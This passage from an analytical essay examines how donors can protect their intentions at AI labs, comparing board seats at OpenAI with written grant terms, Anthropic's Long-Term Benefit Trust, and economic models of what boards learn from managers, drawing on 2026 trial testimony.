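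There isn't good evidence that the seat silenced Open Philanthropy. OpenAI staff reviewed the 2017 grant page before publication, but MIRI's staff also reviewed the page about their grant, so this wasn't special treatment. The OpenAI page also recorded Open Philanthropy's earlier disagreement with the lab. In 2022 someone asked Karnofsky whether OpenAI used agreements that forbid people to criticise it. He replied that he didn't know and hadn't signed one. So he probably wasn't contractually barred from criticising OpenAI, though he may still have been reluctant to do so.

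A better test would compare what Open Philanthropy published about OpenAI with what it published about DeepMind, where it had no seat, before and after March 2017. None of these critics made that comparison. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret. Open Philanthropy might have said less about OpenAI in public because Karnofsky could raise its concerns in person.

The closest thing to direct evidence concerns a different director, Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy before joining OpenAI's board in 2021. She published a paper that included mild criticism of the lab. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2023), argued that Altman used one inoffensive page of it as a pretext for trying to expel her. This is an outsider's reading of Altman's motives, but if it is right, a director who criticises the lab in print risks losing the seat. A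 donor who values the seat therefore has a reason to stay quiet.

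## The case for written terms instead of a seat

The main attraction of putting the donor's intentions in a signed agreement is that it binds the lab even if its managers stop liking the donor. It still applies under the next chief executive, who may never have met the donor. A director, by contrast, can lose the seat by annoying the rest of the board. How much the agreement protects the donor depends on which terms the donor asks for, because each term prevents some actions and not others.

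### Restricting the money

The lab records a restricted gift separately, so the donor can see where the money went. If the gift is for safety research, the lab can't use it to buy computers for a new product, but it can still rearrange the rest of its budget.

Suppose a lab spends $8 million a year of its own money on safety, and a donor gives it $10 million restricted to safety for the coming year. The donor presumably hopes the total will rise to $18 million. But the lab's managers can move the original $8 million to product development and pay for all the safety work out of the gift. Safety spending then rises by only $2 million. The lab has spent the whole gift on safety, as it promised, but most of the gift has in effect paid for product development.

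| | Lab's own money spent on safety | Gift spent on safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | $8 million | none | $8 million |
| Restricted gift, and the lab moves its own money | none | $10 million | $10 million |
| Restricted gift, and the lab must spend $18 million in total | $8 million | $10 million | $18 million |

If a donor has already paid for the safety team's plans, a sensible finance director will send the lab's general money to whichever team is short, even if no manager is trying to cheat the donor.

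A lab that receives a gift restricted to safety can move its own safety money to other work, so the restriction guarantees an increase only to the extent that the gift exceeds the lab's own safety budget. A lab that was spending $12 million of its own on safety could accept a $10 million gift, move $10 million elsewhere, and do no extra safety work. At a lab that spent nothing on safety, all $10 million would be new. Restrictions therefore work best for projects the lab had no plans to do, and they guarantee less to a donor who picks a lab because it already takes safety seriously.

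A condition on total safety spending solves the problem in the example. The lab promises to spend at least $18 million on safety during the year, including the gift, so it breaks the agreement if it moves its own money away. But this promise is much harder to check than a simple restriction. An accountant needs the whole lab's accounts instead of the records for one $10 million budget, and somebody has to decide what counts as safety.

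That decision can involve a lot of money. Some research, like the 2017 training method from OpenAI and DeepMind, serves both safety and products, so a lab could reasonably count it as either. Suppose 30 researchers, who cost $400,000 each, divide their time between safety and products. If the lab records 50% of their time as safety work rather than 30%, its reported safety spending rises by $2.4 million, even though their work hasn't changed. That is more than the $2 million that the simple restriction in the example was sure to add.

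The donor would therefore need technical reviewers as well as an accountant. If together they cost $300,000 a year (an invented figure), that is 3% of the gift, which seems affordable. The burden on the lab is probably larger, since its researchers would have to record how they spend their time and its managers would have to show outsiders confidential budgets and research plans.

A fixed total also goes out of date quickly at a growing lab. OpenAI's expenses in 2018 were 4.6 times those of 2016. If the lab in the example grew that fast and its safety budget kept pace, it would spend about $37 million of its own on safety two years later. It could then move a great deal of money out of safety without falling below $18 million. The donor could ask for a share of the lab's total spending, but managers may not want to promise a share of a budget they can't predict.

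### Stopping payment, or asking for the money back

A donor who pays in installments holds back some of the money until the lab meets a condition, such as hiring the safety researchers it said it would. This limits how much the donor can lose, and it is simple to enforce because the donor only has to withhold the next payment.

The condition has to be clear enough for both sides to agree on whether the lab has met it. They could easily disagree about "satisfactory progress on safety". "Ten more safety researchers" is clearer, but a lab can meet it by giving ten existing staff new job titles. The donor also has less leverage after each payment and none after the last. A $10 million instalment was about 19% of OpenAI's spending in 2018. Losing it would have hurt, but probably not enough to make OpenAI's managers give up a plan they thought essential.

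Withholding money may also hurt the wrong people. If the instalment pays for the safety team, the team may lose staff while the rest of the lab carries on, and a donor who foresees this will hesitate to stop paying. Donors can stop giving without a written condition, as Musk did at OpenAI, but if they agree a condition in advance, the lab knows what will trigger the loss. Commercial investors set such conditions on far larger sums. Amazon's commitment to Anthropic, worth up to $33 billion, includes instalments that depend on milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which is a vendor's page and not a primary source.

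Written terms don't help if the donor can't tell whether the lab has kept them. Reporting and audit rights oblige the lab to send accounts, answer questions and perhaps let an independent reviewer inspect its records. These rights give the donor a chance to use its other terms in time, but they don't themselves stop the lab from doing anything. They fail when the lab doesn't have to report the important fact, can call it confidential, or reports it after the decision. For example, an annual report on safety testing may arrive months after the lab has released a model the donor objects to.

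An agreement can also require the lab to return the money if it breaks the terms. That should deter a lab with large reserves, but it would do much less to deter one that spends money as fast as it arrives. OpenAI had net assets of $2.2 million at the end of 2018, so if a donor had shown then that OpenAI had misspent $20 million, it couldn't have repaid the money without raising more. A court also might not order repayment. The donor may not even want it, because demanding $20 million could close the lab or drive it to investors who care less about safety. Some donors might prefer a clause under which the money goes to another named charity. The lab may still have spent the money, but the other charity would have a reason to watch what the lab does.

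### Vetoes and the power to choose directors

Most of these terms concern the donor's own money, but Open Philanthropy cared more about how OpenAI behaved. A veto would give a donor some control over that. The lab agrees to get the donor's consent before taking certain steps, such as moving its assets into a company or changing its stated mission. The donor doesn't have to measure anything and can act before the damage happens.

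A veto covers only the steps that the agreement names. A lab that has promised not to sell its technology might license it to a company instead, or let its staff move to a new company and leave the old assets behind. A majority of OpenAI's directors could also have deleted a veto that appeared only in the 2017 bylaws, so a donor would have needed a separate contract or a clause that protected the veto.

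Investors in the AI lab Anthropic have had something similar. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes an earlier version of the company's charter that required certain decisions to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by the preferred shareholders. On a board of seven, four directors are only 57%, so a bare majority needed the approval of the investors' director, but five directors could go ahead without it. Outsiders couldn't see which decisions the rule covered, because the list was in a secret agreement.

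The strongest term would give the donor the right to appoint a majority of the directors. This would help in situations that the written terms didn't anticipate. But the donor couldn't control how its appointees vote. They owe their fiduciary duty to the lab, and after a year of working with its managers, they may well come to agree with the managers. A lab is also unlikely to give control to a donor that supplies a quarter of its money. Anthropic tried giving the power to appoint a majority to people with no financial stake in the lab.

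### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, so its directors may put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic didn't think this permission was enough. When it set out the plan, it explained that normally only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors, so directors who are free to serve the public still answer to people who want a return on their investment.

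Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of stock, called Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. The Trust has places for five trustees, who own no shares in Anthropic and are paid only for their work. Anthropic's board chose the first five for one-year terms, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors in consultation with the company.

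Anthropic designed this arrangement for itself, and no donor imposed it. An early version appeared in the company's 2021 investment documents. A donor or investor could ask another lab for the same thing, but would have to accept that the trustees serve the Trust's purpose, which is the same as the company's, and not the donor's intentions.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, Anthropic's outside lawyers for the project, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Trust could at first elect one of the company's five directors, then two, then three. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions and can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse a request in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information or to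 avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

Both accounts describe a right to be notified, not a veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), however, reports that the Trust can stop company decisions. That may refer to newer terms, or just to what the Trust can do through the directors it elects.

The Trust appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in May 2025 (Advanced Television, *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board*, 2025) and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. Anthropic announced that Trust appointees now made up a majority of its seven-member board, well ahead of the deadline.

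By early October one of the Trust's four seats was vacant, according to loops, which left its appointees with three of the six remaining votes. The charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie, so he would have decided any matter on which the Trust's three directors all voted against the other three. The trustees could have restored the Trust's majority by filling the seat, but anyone relying on that majority would have been without it for a while.

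### How others can change or overrule the Trust

Morley and his colleagues describe three ways to make important changes to the Trust. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on them. The trustees and the directors could also do so, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can make changes without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this last route a "failsafe" and explains that the Trust is an experiment it might need to correct. The required supermajority grows over time, as the company gains experience and the stakes rise.

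This is a serious weakness if the donor's worry is that investors will put profit first. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that favors Anthropic's model over OpenAI's but describes Anthropic's tension between mission and profit as unresolved. The paper also states that a supermajority of investors can end the Trust. Outsiders have struggled to find out how large that supermajority must be. When loops read the charter in October 2026, he found no way for shareholders to override the Trust, and he inferred that any such rule must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published.

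The company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Morley and his colleagues mention no such right for the public, whom the Trust is supposed to benefit.

In 2024 the main worry was large technology companies. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* pointed out that Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google, and questioned whether its structure could withstand pressure from them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed in October 2026 for a planned stock market listing, partly answers this by showing that strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of shares that generally carries no votes. These partners could still press the company in other ways, such as by refusing to invest more.

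The same filing gives the founders much more power. Just before the listing, Anthropic will issue them a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the people whose decisions the Trust is meant to check can overrule it. A donor might reasonably trust Anthropic's founders more than its investors, but that trust gives the donor no protection against the founders.

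The Trust's majority also depends on a seat it doesn't fully control. Under the new structure, the Trust elects three directors and other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent before anyone can appoint or remove that person, and the founders will probably control the committee, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Nasdaq normally requires this committee to be independent, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

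Kingston, a business ethics professor, asked in 2026 whether the Trust really elects a majority of the board and answered "Kinda", which seems about right. The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would need four directors to do it, and they can replace only three without the committee's consent. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, made much the same point to La Nación. The Trust should become stronger once most of the founders have left and their special share has gone, and Mowshowitz expects it to run the company then. Until then, it is weakest against the people who now manage Anthropic.

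Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its membership supports this view. The five first trustees included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy in 2017. By October 2026, only one of the five remained, the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation. The other trustees at that point were Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who filled one of two vacancies, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. Someone who has run a central bank through a financial crisis may be better than an alignment researcher at standing up to a chief executive, but the trustees will need good technical advice to know when they should.

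The Trust's publicly reported actions are mostly appointments, which reveal little about what it would do in a serious dispute. Its purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity, is also so broad that one trustee could cite it to delay a powerful model and another could cite it to release the same model quickly. A donor who relies on trustees still has to say precisely what they want the money to do, or the trustees will decide for them.

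### What a lab will sign, and what nobody can foresee

A lab with other sources of money may refuse strict terms. Open Philanthropy might have won some conditions in 2017 because its grant to OpenAI was large, though by Moskovitz's account OpenAI could have managed without it. It isn't publicly known whether Open Philanthropy asked for a veto. A donor would have far less bargaining power at a leading lab now. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic has raised $141 billion, about 4,700 times the 2017 grant.

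Asking for written terms is still useful, because if the lab refuses a reasonable one, the donor learns something about the lab before giving it money. But the lab may then take money from people who ask for nothing, which would leave the donor with no influence.

Labs may also later ask to change the terms they signed. Fortune quoted an expert who wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement, should the company's structure get in the way of a stock market listing at a good price. A donor could face the same request from a lab that says it can't raise money under the old terms. The donor would then have to give up its protection or take the blame for the lab's difficulties.

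The other problem is that nobody can write terms for events they haven't imagined. Investors often ask for a "key man" clause, which gives them rights if a particular person leaves. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, its investors apparently had nothing like one, according to materials that Fortune (2023) reviewed. These investors had plenty of money and good lawyers, and chief executives often leave. A donor in 2017 would have had much more trouble anticipating disputes over the staged release of language models.

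A term can also commit the lab to the wrong thing. A donor who shared OpenAI's early enthusiasm for openness might have required it to publish all its models. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, that donor would have had to waive the condition or insist on a release it now thought dangerous.

A director can deal with such cases as they come up by asking for a delay or suggesting a safeguard. The donor can write some of this flexibility into an agreement, for example by reserving the right to withhold remaining instalments if the lab changes its legal form or chief executive. But the wider that right is, the less the lab can count on the money, and the less reason it has to sign.

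A donor can also ask for both a seat and written terms, although the two may conflict. Suppose the donor's director learns in confidence that the lab is about to break the grant agreement. The donor would want to know at once, but the director owes loyalty to the lab and may not be free to tell them. It would be safer for the donor to have an independent reviewer check that the lab follows the terms, and to leave the director to handle whatever the agreement doesn't cover.

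## What a donor's director can find out

A lab's managers know which AI models are nearly ready, what the safety tests found and which researchers are thinking of leaving, while a donor's director mostly knows what the managers pass on. The director can't oppose a decision they haven't heard about, which limits how much the seat can protect the donor's intentions, even if the other directors would take the donor's side.

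### Why directors know so little

Karnofsky published his essay on nonprofit boards in 2022, after leaving OpenAI's board. He criticises no organisation by name and warns that any remark that seems aimed at a particular one is about at least three. The essay is therefore an experienced director's opinion of boards in general, not a description of OpenAI.

In Karnofsky's experience, directors spend only a few hours a year on the board, and those who ask a lot of questions usually seem to be wasting everyone's time. Many know almost nothing about an organisation they have complete power over. He thinks it is often unclear how directors would find out that the board should step in, perhaps to replace the chief executive.

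Staff could inform directors, but he finds that employees often see directors as mysterious or frightening and tell them little. Employees have good reason to be careful. A researcher who tells a director that the chief executive ignored a test result has to trust a near stranger to keep quiet, and the chief executive can still delay the researcher's promotion.

It is also unclear which director should be looking. Karnofsky writes that the whole board is responsible for the organisation, but individual directors often don't know their own responsibilities, so at crucial moments each may leave the problem to the others. The 2017 arrangement at OpenAI partly addressed this by giving two directors joint oversight of safety and governance.

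Karnofsky expected to be much better informed than the directors he describes. He planned to visit OpenAI weekly, which would come to about 150 hours a year if each visit lasted three hours. He also shared a house with Amodei and Christiano, who could speak to him more freely than to a director they hardly knew. But a donor can't make friendships a condition of a grant, and they stop being useful when the friends leave the lab, as Amodei did to help found Anthropic.

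Karnofsky says major funders might make good directors, because they may care enough about the mission to confront a chief executive. Someone whose organisation has just given $30 million has more reason to read the board papers than a celebrity appointed to improve the lab's image.

### What managers have reason to tell the board

Even a director with plenty of time depends on what managers are willing to share. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) start from the fact that a board both advises and supervises the chief executive. If a chief executive tells the board her doubts about a product, she may get useful advice, but the directors will also know enough to delay the product or question her judgement. An independent board supervises more strictly, so she may tell it less. Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management can sometimes be best.

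A donor usually wants a director to supervise, but if the director challenges every plan, managers have a reason to keep plans to themselves until it is too late to change them. A friendlier director will probably hear about plans sooner but may be less willing to object. Karnofsky was on good terms with OpenAI's leaders, so the theory predicts that they told him a fair amount.

*Strong Managers, Weak Boards?* (Adams and Ferreira, 2009) presents a later model, in which a chief executive's ownership stake and private benefits (such as status or the freedom to pursue a favourite project) have opposite effects on their willingness to share information. Presumably the stake encourages sharing, because an owner makes money when good advice improves a decision. A nonprofit has no shares, so its chief executive lacks this incentive. Altman has repeatedly said that he has no direct stake in OpenAI,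 though he confirmed in court that he has an indirect one through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

Baldenius and Meng (2010), in *Advising and Monitoring CEOs*, found that chief executives may be able to protect their positions by choosing complex projects, which give them a bigger information advantage over the board. Executives at a lab that builds advanced AI have this advantage even if they don't seek it, because the lab's work is already complex.

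In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain how a board can keep all its legal powers and still lose control. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. In their model, which they apply to boards and managers among others, there are several possible projects, and at first neither side knows which are good. Both try to find out. If the board succeeds, it picks the project it likes best. If only the managers succeed, they recommend their own favourite and the board approves it, because without information it would probably pick something worse. The managers then have real authority, even though the board could have refused.

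If the board finds out with probability E and the managers with probability e, the board's expected gain, before the cost of its own effort, is

EB + (1 − E)eαB

Here B is the value to the board of its favourite project, and α is the fraction of that value the board can expect from the managers' favourite. Suppose the board finds out about the projects 10% of the time and the managers 90%. The managers' favourite then goes ahead in the 81% of cases where the managers find out and the board doesn't (90% of 90%), even though the board always has the final say.

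The formula also shows why a trusting board tends to stay ignorant. Raising E by one percentage point is worth 1% of (1 − eα)B. If e is 90%, then 1 − eα is 0.37 when α is 0.7 and 0.82 when α is 0.2, so finding out is worth more than twice as much at the lower α. A director who wrongly thinks α is high will make too little effort, and so may never discover the mistake. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI's leaders shared its values to a high degree, which would have made checking seem less worthwhile.

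Aghion and Tirole also consider whether managers will volunteer information that makes the board's own investigation easier. Suppose the managers' favourite project is worth 100 to them and the alternative is worth nothing. They know which is which 90% of the time, and there is an 80% chance that the board prefers the same one. If the board is well informed, it chooses for itself and the managers can expect 80. If it isn't, it approves whatever they recommend and they can expect 90. So they keep quiet, even though the two sides usually agree. In this model, managers whom the board can overrule will help it investigate only if the chance of agreement is greater than their own chance of being well informed, which is a hard condition to meet at a lab whose managers know their business.

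Managers who have the final say don't face this problem, so they share more. This somewhat supports Hoffman's view that Karnofsky could have advised OpenAI without taking a seat, since an adviser with no vote might hear more than a director. But Aghion and Tirole doubted that the result would hold in more realistic versions of the model. An adviser also can't make the lab act on the problems they hear about.

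A larger board won't necessarily find out more. If several people share the benefit of good supervision, each has less reason to do the work, and under some assumptions about its cost they supervise less in total. Karnofsky describes much the same problem when he writes about confused directors who leave things to one another.

These are theories about incentives, not measurements of real boards. They assume that an uninformed board expects the managers' project to do at least some good, and so approves it. This assumption matters a great deal for AI, because if a project might do serious harm, the board could be better off refusing it. But a board that refused everything it didn't understand would soon stop an AI lab's work.

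### How much a director can conclude from silence

When managers don't mention a problem, how much that should reassure a director depends on how often managers would admit to one if it existed.

Suppose a donor thinks a lab has a 20% chance of drifting from the gift's purpose, and that managers would disclose drift 30% of the time (both figures are invented). Out of 100 such labs, 20 drift, and managers at six of them say so. A director who hears nothing could be at any of the other 94 labs, 14 of which have drifted, so the chance of drift is still about 15%.

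Suppose the director also has an independent source that finds half of the cases the managers don't disclose, or seven of the 14. If that source also reports nothing, the director is at one of 87 labs, seven of which have drifted, so the chance of drift is about 8%.

| What the director has heard | Labs that drifted | Labs that didn't | Chance of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report due yet | 20 | 80 | 20% |
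| Silence from managers | 14 | 80 | 15% |
| Silence from managers and from the independent source | 7 | 80 | 8% |

If the managers say nothing, the donor's worry falls by only five percentage points. If the second source also reports nothing, it falls by seven more, but only because that source finds things that managers hide. A reviewer who relied on the managers' reports would mostly find the six cases the managers had already disclosed.

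How friendly the director is also matters if Adams and Ferreira are right. If managers disclose drift to a strict director only 10% of the time, their silence leaves the chance of drift at about 18%. If they disclose it to a friendlier director 60% of the time, their silence lowers the chance to about 9%, almost as low as with the independent source.

In the example, the source is never wrong when it reports drift. If it instead raised a false alarm at 10% of the labs that haven't drifted, it would produce eight false alarms along with the seven true ones. Managers who denied a reported problem would be right slightly more often than not, and the director would have to persuade the rest of the board to investigate a warning that was probably false.

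### What OpenAI's directors knew in 2022 and 2023

Nobody can observe how often managers at a lab keep things from the board, but three former OpenAI directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Shivon Zilis, testified on the subject under oath in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company.

The clearest example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that the board learned of it through social media, not from the company's leaders (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Lopatto (2026), who live-blogged the trial, reported that Toner had seen screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Toner came to believe that Altman wasn't motivated to help the board oversee the company. Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release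 "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

OpenAI's managers may have honestly thought ChatGPT was too minor to mention, but directors who depended on their judgement of what mattered still missed the most important launch in the lab's history. The managers may not have expected the chatbot to become so popular, and boards don't normally approve every product. Karnofsky himself thinks directors should mostly stay out of the way, except when they are evaluating the chief executive, running the board itself, or dealing with risks and decisions that could permanently limit what the organisation can do. But a lab can't easily take back a widely released AI system, and OpenAI had told the public that release decisions were part of its approach to safety.

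The directors also worried that Altman hadn't disclosed potential conflicts of interest, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a report on McCauley's testimony. Musk's lawyers pointed to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had a stake. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) lists the payments company Stripe, the chip company Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, whose board Altman had chaired until recently. A chief executive owning part of a supplier isn't necessarily wrong, but the directors need to know about it before they approve a contract. Otherwise they may rely on his advice about a deal from which he stands to gain.

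The evidence on safety reviews comes mainly from a manager, Mira Murati. She testified that when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman told her the company's lawyers had agreed that a new model could skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). If Murati's account is right, even the executive in charge of the technology couldn't rely on what Altman told her about the lab's safety process. An outside director who visited once a week would have had little chance of noticing that the statement was false.

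David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert hired by Musk's lawyers, said a board couldn't accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely claiming it didn't need one, even if the model turned out to be safe. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers had asked him to assume these facts, so his testimony is not evidence that this happened.

McCauley described a more general loss of trust. She testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's structure when she joined the board in 2018, but that it relied on the lab's leaders to keep the directors informed. By 2023, she said, the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

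Altman disputed all this in general terms, telling the court that he didn't agree with testimony that depicted him as dishonest (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He attributed his conflict with the board to "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and said he was "not trying to deceive the board" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). When Musk's lawyer put the accusations to him, he mostly asked for the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself, sued only after he failed to gain control, and was trying to harm a competitor. That may well describe Musk's motives, but it doesn't bear on whether the directors knew about ChatGPT.

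The former directors are not neutral witnesses. Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and left the board when he returned. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Michigan Public's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers highlighted messages that appeared to show she had kept Musk informed of the board's decisions after he left it. When asked whether it was part of her job to funnel information to him, she replied "Certainly not", according to California Insider (2026). The jury found for OpenAI on Musk's claims against the lab, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jury did not decide how well Altman had kept the directors informed.

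Their testimony about ChatGPT is nevertheless fairly convincing. Toner and Zilis were on different sides of OpenAI's disputes, they described the same specific event, and a single email to the directors announcing the launch would have refuted them. Their views of Altman's motives deserve less weight. The directors would have been equally uninformed whether he kept information from them because he expected them to interfere, which would fit the economic models, or was just careless about telling people things.

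None of this shows what OpenAI's managers told Karnofsky, who left the board before ChatGPT and the events of 2023. McCauley served alongside him for about three years, but the specific complaints in her reported testimony concern the period after he left. OpenAI was also much smaller when he was on the board and had fewer products to report on. He may have known nearly everything important, or he may have missed things without realizing it.

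The testimony does show how the outside directors eventually learned more. Toner said the decision to dismiss Altman began when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, confided some of his concerns. Sutskever then wrote the board a memo in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Bloomberg reported that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal. So the independent source in this case was a colleague who worked at the lab every day. He took a long time to speak even though he had a vote on the board, and a junior researcher would probably find it harder.

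### Ways to find out more

Karnofsky's main suggestion is a staff liaison, a director whose job is to talk to employees often, promise them confidentiality when they ask for it, and build trust. Regular office hours and visits to company events can help. His planned weekly visits to OpenAI were similar. He says only that he has seen such arrangements improve matters "some amount", which is probably as much as a donor should expect. A promise of confidentiality also protects employees less when few people know the information. If only four people know that a model failed a test, the chief executive could quickly work out who told the board.

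A director can learn more by asking than by waiting for someone to complain. Karnofsky recommends chief executive reviews in which a director interviews the executive's direct reports and perhaps other staff. He admits that people often hold back even when promised anonymity. Still, if a careful interviewer had asked Murati in 2023 whether she could rely on what Altman told her, she might have said something useful, even if she softened it. She wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, and she could have answered without opposing him.

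Closed sessions, in which directors meet without the chief executive or other staff, take less effort. Karnofsky thinks boards should schedule them routinely, because if a director has to request one, everybody will assume that the director has a complaint. The sessions let directors compare what they have each heard, though they don't bring in new information. That might have helped at OpenAI. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, McCauley testified about a time when Altman misled another director about whether McCauley intended to remove Toner. Directors who talk to each other regularly can correct that kind of misunderstanding in a few minutes.

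A session closed to staff requires enough outside directors, though. For part of 2018 Karnofsky was the only director who didn't work at OpenAI, so he would have been the only one there. In 2023 such a session would have excluded Sutskever, the director who knew most about the problem.

Employees who don't want to approach a director in person could use a confidential reporting channel, as long as it goes to the outside directors. If complaints reach the chief executive's office first, staff won't use the channel to complain about the chief executive. The directors also have to investigate the complaints, which takes time, and some will be wrong or malicious. If false alarms were as common as in the earlier example, a board that acted on every warning would be wrong slightly more than half the time.

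The board could require managers to tell every director at least two weeks before they release a new model or make an existing one available to the public. This would leave managers much less room to decide that a launch is too minor to mention. A manager could still break the rule, but the directors would then have a clear breach to discuss instead of an argument about whether someone should have told them.

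In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring in outside evaluators, who could help with the technical questions that directors find hardest. According to Lopatto, Toner testified that building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety. She said the methods of OpenAI's internal safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. A director without technical training can't easily tell a careful test from a careless one, even if managers hand over all the results.

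How much evaluators help a donor's director depends on whom they work for. If they report only to the managers, the managers still decide what the board hears. If managers also choose which models the evaluators see and can end their contract at any time, the evaluators will have some of the same reasons to keep quiet as employees do. A donor should want the evaluators to send their findings directly to the outside directors and to be free to tell those directors when managers refuse them access.

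Evaluators with that much freedom would have a good chance of noticing that a model had skipped its safety review, and they might notice an approaching launch. They would be unlikely to discover that the chief executive owned part of a supplier. To find that out, the board needs a signed list of the chief executive's investments, including indirect ones, and someone to check it against the lab's contracts.

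## What one director can decide

A director appointed by a donor who finds out about a problem has only one vote. On a board of seven that decides by majority, it takes four directors to overrule management, so the donor's director changes the result only if exactly three of the other six also oppose management. If more than three do, they can overrule management without the donor's director.

### How often one vote matters

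Suppose each of the other six directors independently has a 50% chance of opposing management. Exactly three of them oppose it in 20 of the 64 equally likely ways the six can vote, so the donor's vote would break the tie 31% of the time.

But few boards split down the middle on everything, and Karnofsky says directors mostly approve what the staff bring them. If each of the six opposes management with probability p, the chance that the donor's vote is pivotal is

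20p³(1 − p)³

When p is 10%, this is about 1.5%, or roughly one decision in 70.

If one of the other six directors is certain to vote with the donor's director, only two of the remaining five need to join them, and the chance of a majority rises to about 7%. With two certain allies, it is 29%. Musk, who was a donor and a director, asked for two more seats on OpenAI's nonprofit board in October 2017, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever considered the proposal but never agreed to it. Musk also wanted several seats on the board of the for-profit company the founders were discussing that year. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* puts his request at four of seven seats, a majority. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes a plan for four of 12, three short of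 a majority.

Real directors don't decide independently, because they read the same papers, talk to each other, and sometimes work for the chief executive. If three of the other six are managers who always support the chief executive, the donor's director needs all three of the rest to outvote them. Assuming those three vote independently, the chance of that is 12.5% when each opposes management half the time, and 0.1% when each does so 10% of the time.

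Shared information can have the opposite effect. Suppose one decision in ten comes during a crisis, and each director opposes management with probability 50% in a crisis and 5% otherwise. Each director then opposes management slightly less than 10% of the time on average, but the donor's vote is pivotal in 3.3% of decisions, more than twice as often as before. About 94% of these pivotal votes come during crises, so a donor who judged the seat by an ordinary year would probably think it useless.

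### Influence without a majority

A director who argues well can have much more influence than the vote alone provides. In the example with p at 10%, a director who opposes management and persuades nobody gets a majority only 1.6% of the time. If the director's arguments raise each colleague's chance of opposing management to 30%, the director gets a majority 26% of the time. An equally persuasive adviser with no vote would need four of the six directors and would succeed 7% of the time, still more often than a director who persuades nobody. But the adviser might find it harder to be persuasive without a right to attend the meeting.

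A director also needs time with colleagues to persuade them. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he hadn't interacted often with Helen Toner or Tasha McCauley in 2023, and that he saw McCauley at OpenAI about as often as the board met (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). Karnofsky's planned weekly visits would have given him many more chances to change someone's mind before a vote.

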